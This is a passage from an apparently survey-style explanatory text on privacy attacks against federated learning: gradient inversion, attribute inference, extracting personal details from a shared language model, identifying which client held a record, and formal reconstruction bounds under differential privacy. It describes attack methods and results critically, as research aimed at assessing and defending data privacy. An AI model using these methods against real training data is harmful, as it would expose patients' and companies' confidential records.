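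These findings do not cover every model that hospitals use. The older classifier ResNet18 leaked recognisable images from batches of 16 when its layers were in one order but not in another. Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical models, which are often small and work with low-resolution images, resemble the vulnerable ones. The researchers tested only one target image in each setting and excluded attackers who have a model of what the clients' images look like.

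Realistic clients also train for several steps before sending an update. Guo and colleagues tested this with small photographs and batches of 16. When the server treated the whole update as a single gradient, the average LPIPS was 0.28 after one pass over the data and 0.33 after five. When the server had the client's training settings and could simulate the training, the averages were 0.13 and 0.11.

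Guo and colleagues considered even the better reconstructions unsatisfactory and concluded that local training resists the attack. But their figures suggest that much of this protection depends on the server's operator not knowing the training settings. The operator would normally know them, since it supplies the training program. When the settings were known, five passes of local training protected the images no better than one.

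Attackers can also use an image generator, which limits the search to realistic pictures. Guo and colleagues found that one such attack produced convincing images of the right category even when they replaced the client's gradient with random noise. The attack needed only the label and the generator, so its output was a form of imputation, though it would have looked like a serious leak if judged by realism.

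Other generator attacks do use the gradient, and they may behave differently under local training. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) studied clients that each held 16 images and took two to eight training steps before reporting. The clients trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to adapt large models with less compute. More steps did not help most of the attacks that search pixel by pixel, but one generator attack kept improving with more steps when the researchers gave it extra cues about the positions of image parts.

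Honest-but-curious servers, which do not tamper with the model, can also recover records exactly from larger batches. Diana, Xu and colleagues describe attacks that handle up to about 200 records, as long as the batch has fewer records than each record has input values. Colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels easily meet this condition because each has 3,072 values, but patient records with 20 fields would require a batch of fewer than 20. *SPEAR++* (2025), which makes this approach faster for large batches, acknowledges that it is still poorly understood when gradient inversion is a realistic threat.

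That uncertainty has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. The model used tabular data, so the reassuring results for photographs do not show that the authority was wrong. Anyone assessing such a project would have to consider the number of records per batch, the type of model and whether the server could tamper with it.

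### Attribute inference in federated regression

An attacker who knows most of a record doesn't need to search for the whole input. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict a number, such as income or a medical bill. The attacker knows all but one field of a client's records, as well as the number the model is meant to predict. The attacker tries each possible value of the missing field and keeps the one that gives the smallest prediction error.

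This works best when the model fits the client's data closely and the missing field strongly affects the prediction. For a linear model and a field with two possible values, Diana, Marfoq and colleagues proved that

accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E / θ²

Here E is the model's mean squared error on the client's records, and θ is the weight of the missing field. The attacker can choose wrongly only if the model's error on that record is at least θ/2, so each mistake adds at least θ²/4 to the total squared error. Suppose smoking adds 20 (in thousands of dollars) to the predicted bill. If E is 25, the attacker is right for at least 75 per cent of the records. If the model fits the client's records more closely and E falls to 4, the minimum rises to 96 per cent.

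The attacker therefore wants a model that fits one client's data as closely as possible. A passive attacker uses the last model the client sent, before the server averages it with the others. An active attacker runs the server and keeps returning the client's own model, slightly modified, instead of the shared one. Over repeated rounds of training, the model then overfits to that client's data.

The researchers tested both attacks on small neural networks. Each client made one pass over its data per round, in batches of 32, for 100 rounds, and the active attacker then added 50 more rounds. The medical dataset had 1,339 records split between two clients, and the missing field was whether the person smoked. The census data covered either Louisiana (15,982 records, ten clients) or all US states and Puerto Rico (332,900 records, 51 clients), and the missing field was gender. The table shows how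 often each attacker inferred the missing field correctly. The older attack chooses the values whose gradients best match the client's updates.

| Data and missing field | Older attack, passive | New attack, passive | New attack, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: smoking | 87.3% | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| Louisiana census: gender | 60.4% | 75.3% | 94.3% |
| National census: gender | 55.0% | 55.8% | 78.1% |

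The smoking result is weak evidence of a leak, although it looks the most alarming. About 80 per cent of people in this dataset do not smoke, so an attacker who always guessed "non-smoker" would be right about that often. Smokers also have much higher bills, so a model trained on other people could probably identify many of them. The main results compare the new attack with older attacks, not with this kind of imputation.

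For the Louisiana result, the researchers divided the records unevenly, which strengthened the link between gender and income within each client's data. With an even split, the passive attack did slightly worse than the older one.

The national data give the clearest evidence, because each client holds records from its own region. The passive attacker did little better than chance on these data. The active attacker was right 78 per cent of the time against the same clients, so forcing them to overfit revealed information that the passive attacker could not get. Clients with fewer records were more vulnerable because their models overfit more easily.

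In the Louisiana tests, increasing local training to five passes per round made the older attack no better than guessing but had little effect on the new passive attack. A defence that works against attacks on gradients may therefore fail against attacks on the locally trained model.

### Extracting text from other clients

Language models can repeat parts of their training text, so one client might recover another's data from the shared model without seeing any individual update. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Simple Yet Effective* with five simulated clients that adapted existing language models to Chinese legal documents over ten rounds. The attacker was an honest-but-curious client trying to recover names, addresses, birthdays and other personal details from another client's documents.

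The attacker found personal details in their own documents and collected the passages just before them, each up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long. A passage might end with "the defendant, born on". The attacker gave each of the 71,006 passages to the shared model 15 times and recorded the continuations. The researchers counted a detail as extracted if a continuation began with it exactly. They considered only the 8,870 details that appeared in the victim's documents but not in the attacker's.

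Across five models, the attacker extracted between 19.7 and 30.7 per cent of these details. The share rose to 56.6 per cent for one model, Qwen1-8B, with about three million passages of varying lengths and some extra training on the attacker's own data. Names, addresses and birthdays were the easiest to extract. Longer entries such as medication records never appeared, partly because the test required an exact match.

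These percentages overstate what an attacker would learn. Qwen1-8B produced about one of the victim's details for every 500 queries with the smaller set of passages, and one for every 9,000 with the larger set. The attacker has no list of correct answers, so they would have to pick the real details out from the many other names and dates. An extracted birthday is also of little use if the attacker doesn't know whose it is.

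Many of the details may not have come from the victim's documents. Hu and colleagues ran the same attack on two models before and after federated training.

| Model | Extracted only after training | Extracted only before training | Extracted both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1-8B | 682 | 518 | 1,801 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 407 | 405 | 2,161 |

Hu and colleagues treat the details in the first column as memorised during federated training. But the models' output is partly random, so two runs would differ even without any training in between. In total, Qwen1-8B produced 164 more details after training than before, or 1.8 per cent of the 8,870, and Baichuan2-7B produced two more. The models may have memorised some details and forgotten others, but the totals give little sign of a large leak.

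A test of masking supports the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues replaced every personal detail they had labelled in the training documents with asterisks and retrained Qwen1-8B. The attacker still extracted 2,017 details, compared with 2,034 without masking. The researchers attribute this partly to details they had failed to label and partly to the models' original training data, which probably included the same public documents. The attacker may also have guessed some common names and dates correctly.

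To rule out earlier exposure, they repeated the attack on two models that they say had not been trained on Chinese legal documents. After one round of federated training, the attacker extracted 23.0 per cent of the details from OLMo2-7B and 26.4 per cent from Llama-2-7B. These results make earlier exposure a less likely explanation, but the attacker could still have guessed some of the details. To measure how much the victim's documents contributed, researchers would need to compare these scores with those of the same models trained without those documents.

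## Client identity: which participant a record came from

In source inference, the attacker already knows that one of the clients trained on a record and tries to identify which one. As with membership inference, researchers can define it as a game.

1. Several clients train a model together, and each training record belongs to exactly one of them.
2. The challenger picks a training record at random and gives it to the attacker.
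3. The attacker, usually the server, names a client and wins if that client holds the record.

If ten clients hold equal numbers of records, a random guess at a record's client is right 10 per cent of the time. Among the four hospitals, an attacker who always names hospital A is right 40 per cent of the time, because A holds 40 per cent of the records. An attack is useful only if it is right more often than these guesses.

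The harm depends on what the client's identity reveals. *Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hospitals that train a COVID-19 model together. Membership shows only that a person took a test, but the name of the hospital may place that person in a high-risk region and expose them to discrimination. When the clients are companies, the most valuable secret may be which company a record came from.

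### Comparing the clients' losses

Hu and colleagues, who are not the team behind the legal-text attack, assume an honest-but-curious server that receives each client's model. The server runs every model on the record and names the client whose model has the smallest loss. The researchers derived this rule from Bayes' theorem. If we ignore uncertainty about the other training records, their result is

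new odds = old odds × e^((L_without − L_k) / γ)

Here L_k is the loss of client k's model on the record, L_without is the typical loss of models that did not train on it, and γ describes how random the training is. Suppose the server is estimating the probability that the woman's record came from hospital C, which holds 20 per cent of the records, so the old odds are 1 to 4. If C's model has a loss of 0.4, the typical loss is 0.9 and γ is 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the probability rises from 20 to 65 per cent. If C's loss were also 0.9, the probability would stay at 20 per cent.

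This also works when clients do not send whole models. If they send gradients, the server can apply each client's gradients to the shared model to obtain that client's version. If they send only predictions on a public dataset, the server can train a copy that imitates each client. *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) describes another method, for models trained on networks of linked records. An eavesdropper reconstructs the features of each client's data from that client's gradients, then picks the client whose features are closest to the target's.

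In practice, the attacker must usually establish membership before looking for the source, as *FinP* (2025) describes. If the attacker wrongly concludes that a record was used in training, they will also attribute it to a client wrongly, because some client always has the smallest loss, even on a record that no client trained on.

Hu and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients over 20 rounds, using 100 target records from each client. They varied how much the clients' data differed and how many passes each client made over its data per round. The table shows how often the server identified the right client when the clients used federated averaging.

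| Dataset | Similar data, 1 pass | Similar data, 10 passes | Very different data, 1 pass | Very different data, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 15.6% | 28.2% | 67.1% | 66.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 51.1% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 12.1% | 13.5% | 58.4% | 42.3% |

These are the results from the best round of each run, which a real attacker could not identify in advance.

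The highest figure, 67.1 per cent, is weaker evidence that the models memorised records than the 51.1 per cent for photographs. When the clients' data were very different, one client might hold most of the photographs of deer. A server that knew this could attribute any deer photograph to that client, including one that nobody had trained on. This is a form of imputation, and Hu and colleagues compared their attack only with random guessing, not with imputation. The 51.1 per cent came from clients whose data were almost alike, so knowing a photograph's category was little help to the server. Those models had overfitted, meaning that they did much better on their own training records than on new ones. The models for handwritten digits handled new digits almost as well as old ones, so the server could learn little from their losses.

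Record-level differential privacy weakened the attack but made the models too inaccurate to be useful. With moderately different photographs at each client, the server's success rate in identifying the client fell from 55.8 to 19.5 per cent, while the shared model's accuracy fell from 70.1 to 9.9 per cent, no better than guessing among ten categories. The server was still right about twice as often as it would have been by chance. Record-level noise limits the effect of one record, but it does not necessarily hide broad differences between clients' data.

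### Hiding the source and hiding participation

A hospital may announce that it takes part in a project and still want to hide which records it supplied. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026), a study of motion-sensor data from vehicles, distinguishes this aim from hiding participation. Client-level differential privacy hides participation, while the study's goal is to prevent records from being attributed to clients already known to participate.

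Hiding which hospital held the woman's record is easier than hiding hospital C's participation. The result only has to be nearly the same whether B or C held her record, which can be achieved without any noise. If each hospital computes one gradient on all its records, and observers see only the total over all records, her record adds the same amount wherever it is held. With several local training steps, the match is no longer exact, because the effect of her record depends on the other records at the same hospital.

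Removing the senders' names from separate updates protects the senders less. Earlier work cited in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* found that simple classifiers can tell clients' gradients apart when the clients' data differ, so a server might recognise a client by its update. *Protection against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning using Unary Encoding* (Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi, 2024) proposes a defence that combines shuffling the clients' messages with encoding each number as a string of ones and zeros.

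### The secrets in MELLODDY

The ten pharmaceutical companies in the MELLODDY project most wanted to hide which of them a record came from. They held data on about 20 million chemical compounds, most of them not yet protected by patents. According to the project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the companies wanted to learn from one another's data without disclosing the chemistry and biology each had worked on.

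The companies jointly trained only the first part of the model, called the trunk. Each kept its own final layers, called the head, which predict how strongly a compound acts on the proteins or other targets that company studies. The server therefore never received the heads or their updates.

Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022) set out the risk analysis in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*. They listed the secrets, asked who might learn each one, rated the harm from 1 to 4 and then estimated how easily an attack could succeed. The secrets were the compounds, the targets, the activity values and the model itself. They considered the partners and the server as possible attackers, but not hackers or other outsiders.

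| What an attacker might learn | Possible attacker | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| That a company used a certain compound | Partner or server | 4 |
| That a company used a certain unpublished target | Partner or server | 4 |
| Part of the shared trunk | Server | 3 |

The analysis distinguishes learning that some company used a compound or target from learning which company did, and rates both at the maximum severity.

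Pejo and colleagues focused on membership inference for compounds and tested it on public data divided among ten simulated companies. The model receives each compound as a fingerprint, a row of 32,000 positions of which usually fewer than 70 are filled. If a position is empty in every compound in a batch, its weights have a gradient of zero. To test whether a known compound was in the batch, the attacker therefore checks whether most of the weights at each of its filled positions have a nonzero gradient.

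On the combined update of all ten companies, this test was 82 per cent accurate. It flagged every compound in the batch, but also about 35 per cent of those that were absent. As with the insurer's customers, most flags would be wrong if few of the compounds checked were present. A different attack, on the finished trunk, was 62 per cent accurate.

An attacker with a single company's update would do better. Oldenhof and colleagues put the accuracy in that case above 90 per cent, so a server that could read separate updates would pose a serious risk. The 93 per cent that also appears in Pejo and colleagues' analysis is a different measure, their estimate of the chance that at least one of the two attacks succeeds. They treated each attack's accuracy as an independent chance of success, a method that would give 75 per cent even if both attacks guessed by coin toss.

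### Why the companies rejected differential privacy

Pejo and colleagues tested record-level differential privacy under favourable conditions, with all the public data in one place. At ε = 7.3, the model was useless. With a tenth of the noise, it trained well, but ε rose to 184,365, which guarantees practically nothing. Client-level differential privacy is the only proven defence they know against attributing compounds to partners when partners join or leave, but it needs even more noise.

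The companies also gained only a little accuracy by collaborating. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the federated models were typically 4 per cent better than a company's own at classifying molecules as active or inactive. Noise that lowered accuracy by more than this would have removed the reason to collaborate.

Some less demanding defences worked well in the tests. When each company replaced the smallest values in its update with zero, the attack on updates fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and the attack on the trunk fell to 54 per cent. The model's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 73.4 per cent. But this defence offers no formal guarantee, and an attacker who knows about it might design a better test.

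### What secure aggregation protected

MELLODDY chose secure aggregation, with an extra mask that all the partners knew but the server did not, so the server could read neither the separate updates nor their sum. The partners removed the extra mask and saw the sum, so a partner could still discover that some company had used a compound, but not which company.

*Privacy @ MELLODDY* (Pejó, Remeli and Ács) describes hiding which participant a record came from as the project's main privacy objective. It compares the protection to k-anonymity, in which each record could belong to any of k candidates. This is valuable to a company because rivals cannot connect a compound to its research strategy. But a company that finds its own unpublished compound in the sum still learns that it has a competitor.

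Secure aggregation also does not reduce what the finished model reveals about its training data. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (2025) tested membership inference on models that predict molecular properties and found significant risks in every dataset. Molecules from the rarer classes, often the most valuable in drug discovery, were particularly vulnerable.

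The same design would give less protection to the woman in hospital C's registry. It could hide which hospital treated her, but anyone who found out that she was in the registry would still learn her diagnosis.

### When a company joins or leaves

A change in membership can undo this protection. Suppose a partner tests a compound in every round and usually gets a positive result. If the positive results stop when one company leaves, the partner can infer that this company probably supplied the compound. Likewise, if positive results begin when a company joins, the new company is the likely source.

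Pejo and colleagues simulated one of ten companies leaving the federation. The membership test was positive in 26 of 30 passes through the data while all ten took part, and in none of the next 30 after the company left. If the departure had made no difference, the probability of such a split would have been about 4 in ten trillion. Other compounds might give a less clear result, given how often the test gave false positives in the earlier experiment, but an attacker can repeat the test over many rounds.

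The contract can allow companies to join or leave only in groups. If three leave together, a rival learns that at least one of them probably used the compound. If only two leave, the rival can infer that each is quite likely to have used it. Under this rule, a company that wants to leave may have to wait for others. Alternatively, the contract can fix the membership for the whole of training.

A lost connection can have the same effect as a departure, and a rival might cause one by flooding a company's network with traffic. MELLODDY therefore required every company to stay connected. It also left out the part of secure aggregation that recovers from dropouts, so that if a company disconnected, the others could not obtain a total that excluded it.

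### The cost to contribution scoring

Partners who sell a joint model may want to divide the income by how much each contributed. The standard method, the Shapley value, measures how much a client improves the model when it joins each possible group of other clients, and averages the results. With ten clients, the exact calculation covers 1,024 possible groups, including the empty one. Even approximations normally need each client's separate update, which secure aggregation hides.

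A simpler score compares the full model with a version that leaves out one client's update. This is essentially the same comparison that exposes a departing company's compounds. Under secure aggregation, only the client itself can make this comparison, by subtracting its own update from the total, and it has an incentive to exaggerate its score.

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores that work with secure aggregation. One of them, Fair-Private, averages how much the full model loses without a client's update and how much the starting model gains from that update alone. Suppose the starting model scores 50 on a test and the full model scores 70. If the full model scores 66 without hospital C's update, and the starting model scores 58 with only C's update, the loss is 4 and the gain is 8, so C's average is 6. Fair-Private then scales all the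 clients' averages so that they add up to the full model's score. This is fairer than measuring only the loss, but clients still report on themselves.

The other score, Everybody-Else, uses only reports from the other clients. Each of them reports how much better the full model is than a model with only its own update, and how much better a model with every update except its own is than the starting model. When Hospital C is scored, the larger group of updates in each comparison includes Hospital C's, so the score reflects its contribution indirectly. A client cannot directly inflate its own score, although it might still try to lower the scores of others. The method can give credit to a client that contributed nothing.

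Both scores need a test set that represents everyone's data, which would be hard to agree on when each company studies different targets. Another approach tests selected groups of clients, but Jaramillo Velez and colleagues note that it reveals the totals for those groups, which leaves fewer clients that each record could have come from.

### Combining many rounds

If different clients take part in each round, an attacker may not have to wait for a client to leave permanently. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) shows how an honest-but-curious server can combine the totals from these rounds to infer a property of one client, such as whether it holds a particular record.

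The server first trains a detector on its own similar data. The detector gives an update a score that tends to be higher if the client trained on the target record. Because the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the update, the score of several clients' summed updates equals the sum of their individual scores. Suppose clients A and B take part in one round with a total score of 3, B and C in the next with 8, and A and C in another with 7. The server can solve these three equations to get scores of 1 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C, so C probably holds the record.

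Real scores change from round to round, so the server needs more equations than there are clients. The method estimates an average score for each client, then looks for the set of record holders that best fits all the totals. It also accounts for the detector being more reliable in some rounds than in others.

The researchers tested this with 50 clients, five of which held the target record. The server picked ten clients at random in each of 300 rounds. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if the server finds most of the holders and wrongly flags few others. In two of the settings, the method reached peak scores of 79 and 86 per cent, whereas flagging all 50 clients would have scored 18 per cent.

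Kerkouche and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation gives very limited privacy in practice, but their attack needs particular conditions. With 50 clients, it took about 100 rounds to work well, or twice as many rounds as clients. It became less accurate with more clients or more data per client, and some of the tests gave each client only 25 or 50 records. A federation of millions of phones would never run enough rounds, and a phone that takes part once gives the server only one equation. If the same ten companies take part in every round, the server sees only the total for all ten and cannot separate their contributions. The attack best fits federations between these extremes, such as 50 small clinics that take turns.

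### When the group is too small

A small group may provide little anonymity even when its membership never changes. Each partner can rule itself out, so a MELLODDY company trying to trace a rival's compound has at most nine candidates. Five companies later trained OpenFold3, a model of molecular structures, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. In a group that size, secure aggregation could leave each company with at most four candidates.

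The candidates are rarely equally likely. If hospital A discovers that another hospital used the woman's record, then based only on each hospital's number of records, the probability that it came from B is 50 per cent, from C 33 per cent and from D 17 per cent. If A also knows that she lives near C, it can be almost certain that the record came from C. Similarly, if patents and publications show that only two of ten companies work on a certain kind of molecule, there may effectively be only two candidates for the source of such a compound.

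Partners who collude can narrow the group further. If A and B share their updates, they can subtract both from the total to get the sum of C's and D's updates. If C joins them, they can calculate D's update exactly, and secure aggregation no longer protects D.

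## Why hiding membership limits reconstruction, and why the reverse fails

An attacker who can recover a record can also work out whether it was used in training. Suppose the attacker knows that hospital C trained on one of two records, either a 63-year-old woman's or a 47-year-old man's. If the attacker can reconstruct the age in the training record to within five years, they can identify the record by picking the candidate with the closer age. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) show in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* that this works whenever the reconstruction error is less than half the distance between the candidates. A defence that prevents attackers from telling any two records apart must therefore also prevent accurate reconstruction.

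*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) describes a similar way to turn an attribute inference attack into a membership test. An attacker who holds a complete record runs the attack with one field hidden and answers "member" if the attack returns that field's true value. This test has the same advantage as the attribute inference attack.

Limiting reconstruction does not necessarily hide membership. Membership is a yes-or-no question, while a record can have trillions of possible values, so an attacker may learn whether a record was in the training data and still know almost nothing about what it contains.

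### The informed adversary

Balle and colleagues assume an "informed adversary" who knows the training method, the finished model's weights and every training record except one. In the hospitals' project, this attacker would know the records of 9,999 of the 10,000 patients. Hospitals A, B and C would know only 9,000, even if they pooled everything they had.

Balle and colleagues admit that this informed adversary is unrealistic, but a defence that works against it also works against any attacker who knows less. The definition of differential privacy implicitly assumes the same adversary, since it compares two datasets that differ by one unit.

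Balle and colleagues proved that, without added noise, the informed adversary can recover the missing record exactly from a logistic regression model by solving a system of equations. For image classifiers, they trained a second neural network to reconstruct the record. The attacker trains thousands of models, each on the known records plus a different extra picture, and the second network learns to reconstruct the extra picture from a model's weights.

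On handwritten digits and small photographs, the reconstructions were on average closer to the target than the most similar other picture. Having 50,000 other photographs in the training set made almost no difference. The attack failed if the attacker did not know the model's starting weights, but this gives little protection in federated learning because the server sends those weights to every client in the first round.

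### The e^ε bound

Balle and colleagues call a training procedure reconstruction robust (ReRo) if there is an upper limit, γ, on the probability that any attack recovers the missing record to within a set error η:

Pr[d(x, x̂) ≤ η] ≤ γ

The limit depends on what the attacker considers possible beforehand. Let κ be the success rate of the best blind guess, made without seeing the model. In the earlier example, an attacker who always guessed the registry's most typical patient succeeded 4 per cent of the time, so κ was 0.04. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, then

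γ ≤ κ · e^ε

The proof takes four steps.

1. Fix the other records and the attack. For each possible record x, collect all the trained models from which the attack would produce a guess within η of x. Call this set S_x.
2. Now imagine that a fixed stand-in, such as a row of zeros, replaces x in the training data. By the definition of differential privacy, training on x produces a model in S_x at most e^ε times as often as training on the stand-in does.
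3. A model trained on the stand-in contains no information about x, so a guess based on it is a blind guess. Averaged over all the possible records, it succeeds with probability at most κ.
4. The attack on the real model therefore succeeds with probability at most e^ε times κ.

The proof does not depend on the attacker's method or computing power, so the limit also applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet. If δ is not 0, it is added to the limit.

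### What the bound permits

Suppose a record has 40 bits of uncertainty, so about 1.1 trillion versions are equally likely. A blind guess at the exact record has a 9 in 10^13 chance of success. The limit on reconstruction is e^ε times that chance. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the limit is about 3 in 10^9. At ε = 20, it is 0.04 per cent.

For secrets that are easy to guess, κ · e^ε soon exceeds 1 and limits nothing. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with even odds, it is about 1,490 at ε = 8. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, derive a sharper limit that never exceeds 1:

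success rate ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

Here p is the probability that the attacker would guess correctly without the model. Seeing the model can multiply the odds of a correct guess by at most e^ε. The formula covers both membership and reconstruction, so the two can be compared at the same ε.

| Secret | Blind guess | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 | Limit at ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, with even odds | 50% | 73% | 99.97% | Almost 100% |
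| Yes-or-no diagnosis, with even odds | 50% | 73% | 99.97% | Almost 100% |
| Diagnosis that 1% of people have | 1% | 2.7% | 96.8% | Almost 100% |
| Four digits of a licence plate | 0.01% | 0.03% | 23% | Almost 100% |
| Record with 40 bits of uncertainty | 9 in 10^13 | 2 in 10^12 | 3 in 10^9 | 0.04% |

At ε = 8, an attacker might become almost certain that the woman's record was used, yet have practically no chance of recovering all 40 bits of it. But if the attacker wants only her diagnosis, the guarantee is as weak as it is for membership. The protection depends on how uncertain the attacker is about the secret beforehand, and there may be very little uncertainty about a single sensitive field.

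These figures assume that δ is 0. With δ = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, the limit for the 40-bit record at ε = 8 would be about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it due to δ. For Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, Balle and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the privacy budget with another parameter, ρ. Their limit is

γ ≤ e^(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²)

as long as ρ is less than ln(1/κ). A value of ρ = 1.05 guarantees ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵. For the 40-bit record it gives a limit of about 15 in a billion, several hundred times lower than the limit based on ε and δ.

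### One leaked bit

Suppose the hospitals publish only whether the sum of all the patients' ages is odd or even. An informed adversary who holds the woman's record can add up the other 9,999 ages. Because her age, 63, is odd, including her changes whether the sum is odd or even, so the adversary can tell with certainty whether she is in the registry.

Another attacker knows that she is in the registry but does not have her record. This attacker learns from the same fact only whether her age is odd or even. A single bit can at most double the success rate of a blind guess, so the probability of recovering a 40-bit record rises from 9 to at most 18 in 10^13. Publishing the fact reveals almost nothing about the record, but it does not protect membership and does not satisfy differential privacy for any ε.

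An attacker can try to turn a membership test into a reconstruction attack by picking a possible record at random and testing it. *Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) proves that this attack's advantage equals the membership test's advantage divided by the number of possible records. A test with an advantage of 0.47 would give a reconstruction advantage of 0.235 for a field with two equally likely values, but only about 4 in 10^13 for the 40-bit record.

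A very accurate membership test is more dangerous if the attacker has a short list of candidate records. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) studies an attacker who tests every candidate on a list. The attack works only if the test finds most of the true records and rarely flags a false one. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a list of 1,000 candidates produces about one false alarm, so the true record would stand out, but a list of all 1.1 trillion possible records would produce about 1.1 billion false alarms.

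Balle and colleagues also prove a limited converse. A procedure satisfies differential privacy if it resists exact reconstruction by attackers who have narrowed the record down to two candidates, for every possible pair. For ε = 1, this means that no attacker who starts out 73 per cent sure of one candidate can be right more than 73 per cent of the time. Protection against reconstruction therefore implies protection of membership only if it holds against attackers who already know almost everything about the record.

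### A tighter bound for DP-SGD

The most common way to train a neural network with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each training step has four parts.

1. The program picks each record with probability q.
2. It computes the gradient of each chosen record and shortens any gradient longer than a set length C. With C = 1, for example, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
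3. It adds up the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.
4. It uses the result to update the model.

In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) first tested how well an informed adversary could reconstruct images when training used DP-SGD. The attacker saw the noisy gradient from every step, subtracted the contributions of the known records, and searched for the image that best explained the remainder. The attack began to work at ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small colour photographs. An older attack by Balle and colleagues, which uses only the finished model, was far less accurate at large ε.

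A failed attack cannot rule out a better one, so Hayes and colleagues also derived a new upper limit. They worked directly from the noise in DP-SGD instead of summarising it as a single ε. If every record takes part in every step, the limit after T steps can be written as

γ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T / σ)

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve to a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the opposite. Suppose the attacker has ten equally likely candidates, so κ is 0.1, and training takes 100 steps. With σ = 10, the attacker can be right at most 39 per cent of the time. With half as much noise, the limit rises to 76 per cent.

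To check whether the limit was realistic, Hayes and colleagues designed an attack that uses such a list of candidates. At each training step, the attacker subtracts the known records' gradients from the noisy gradient, then takes the dot product of the remainder with the gradient each candidate would have produced. The attacker adds up each candidate's dot products over all steps and chooses the candidate with the highest total. Like the gradient tests for membership, this attack relies on different records' gradients pointing in different directions.

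On models that classify small photographs, the attack succeeded almost as often as the limit allowed at ε = 1, 10 and 100. In tests with handwritten digits, it succeeded less often as the list of candidates grew. Its success rate stayed fairly close to the limit for lists of up to 1,024 candidates when ε was below 10, but the gap widened at higher ε.

Hayes and colleagues then varied the share of records used in each step, keeping the number of steps at 100 and adjusting the noise to hold ε at 4.

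| Share of records in each step | Upper limit | Attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No model (blind guess) | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 20% | 15% |
| 99% | 35% | 32% |

Two projects can therefore report the same ε and expose their records to different risks of reconstruction. Swanberg and colleagues' formula uses only ε, so if δ were 0 it would allow a success rate of up to 86 per cent for both. A hospital that trains on nearly all its records in every step would be at the riskier end of this range, so it should report q, σ and T along with ε.

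### Photographs and patient records

The handwritten digits have 784 pixels and the colour photographs have 3,072 values, which may help explain why the photographs were harder to reconstruct. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) proved in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* that no informed adversary can accurately reconstruct a record with d independent values if ρ is far below d.

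They also found an attack that succeeds when ρ is far above d, for linear regression with noise added to the finished weights. Before the noise is added, the gradients of all the records cancel out, apart from a known correction term. The attacker adds up the gradients of the known records at the published weights, and the imbalance points approximately in the direction of the missing record. In tests on photographs of different sizes, the error depended on the ratio of ρ to d, as the theory predicted.

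The threshold depends on how many values vary independently, which can be fewer than the number stored. If the records effectively have only s independent dimensions and the attacker knows which ones, the threshold falls from d to s. For a patient record with 20 numerical fields, the threshold would be at most about 20, which corresponds to an ε of about 50 when δ is 10⁻⁵. It is lower still if blood pressure, weight and age rise and fall together. For a colour photograph with 3,072 independent values, the threshold would correspond to an ε of about 3,400.

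A budget that protects photographs may therefore fail to protect tables. Even below the threshold, the result rules out only accurate reconstruction of the whole record, so an attacker might still infer a single sensitive field. The attack has been proved to succeed only for linear regression, so the threshold could differ for neural networks.

### When the attacker already knows part of the record

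In *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy*, Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026) argue that reconstruction robustness can mislead in two ways. Their first objection is that the blind-guess rate κ assumes one best guess for all targets, but an attacker who knows a patient's age, treatment and surname can adapt the guess to that patient.

Suppose the hospitals calculate κ for a complete stranger and get 9 in 10^13. At ε = 8, they would then expect attacks to succeed at most 3 times in 10^9. But an insurer that already knows everything in the record except a yes-or-no diagnosis can fill in the diagnosis correctly half the time by tossing a coin, so its success rate exceeds the supposed limit even if the model leaks nothing.

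Guerra-Balboa and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training on handwritten digits with DP-SGD. The informed adversary knew 999 training images and had eight candidates for the missing one. Its success rate stayed within Hayes and colleagues' limit when it knew nothing else, but exceeded the limit when the adversary also knew which digit the image showed, or held the image itself and was testing membership.

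This is a serious warning about how to apply the bound, but it does not refute the proof. Swanberg and colleagues account for partial knowledge by calculating the blind-guess rate for an attacker who already has the known fields. In the insurer's case, that rate is 50 per cent and the limit at ε = 8 becomes 99.97 per cent, so the bound holds but guarantees almost nothing.

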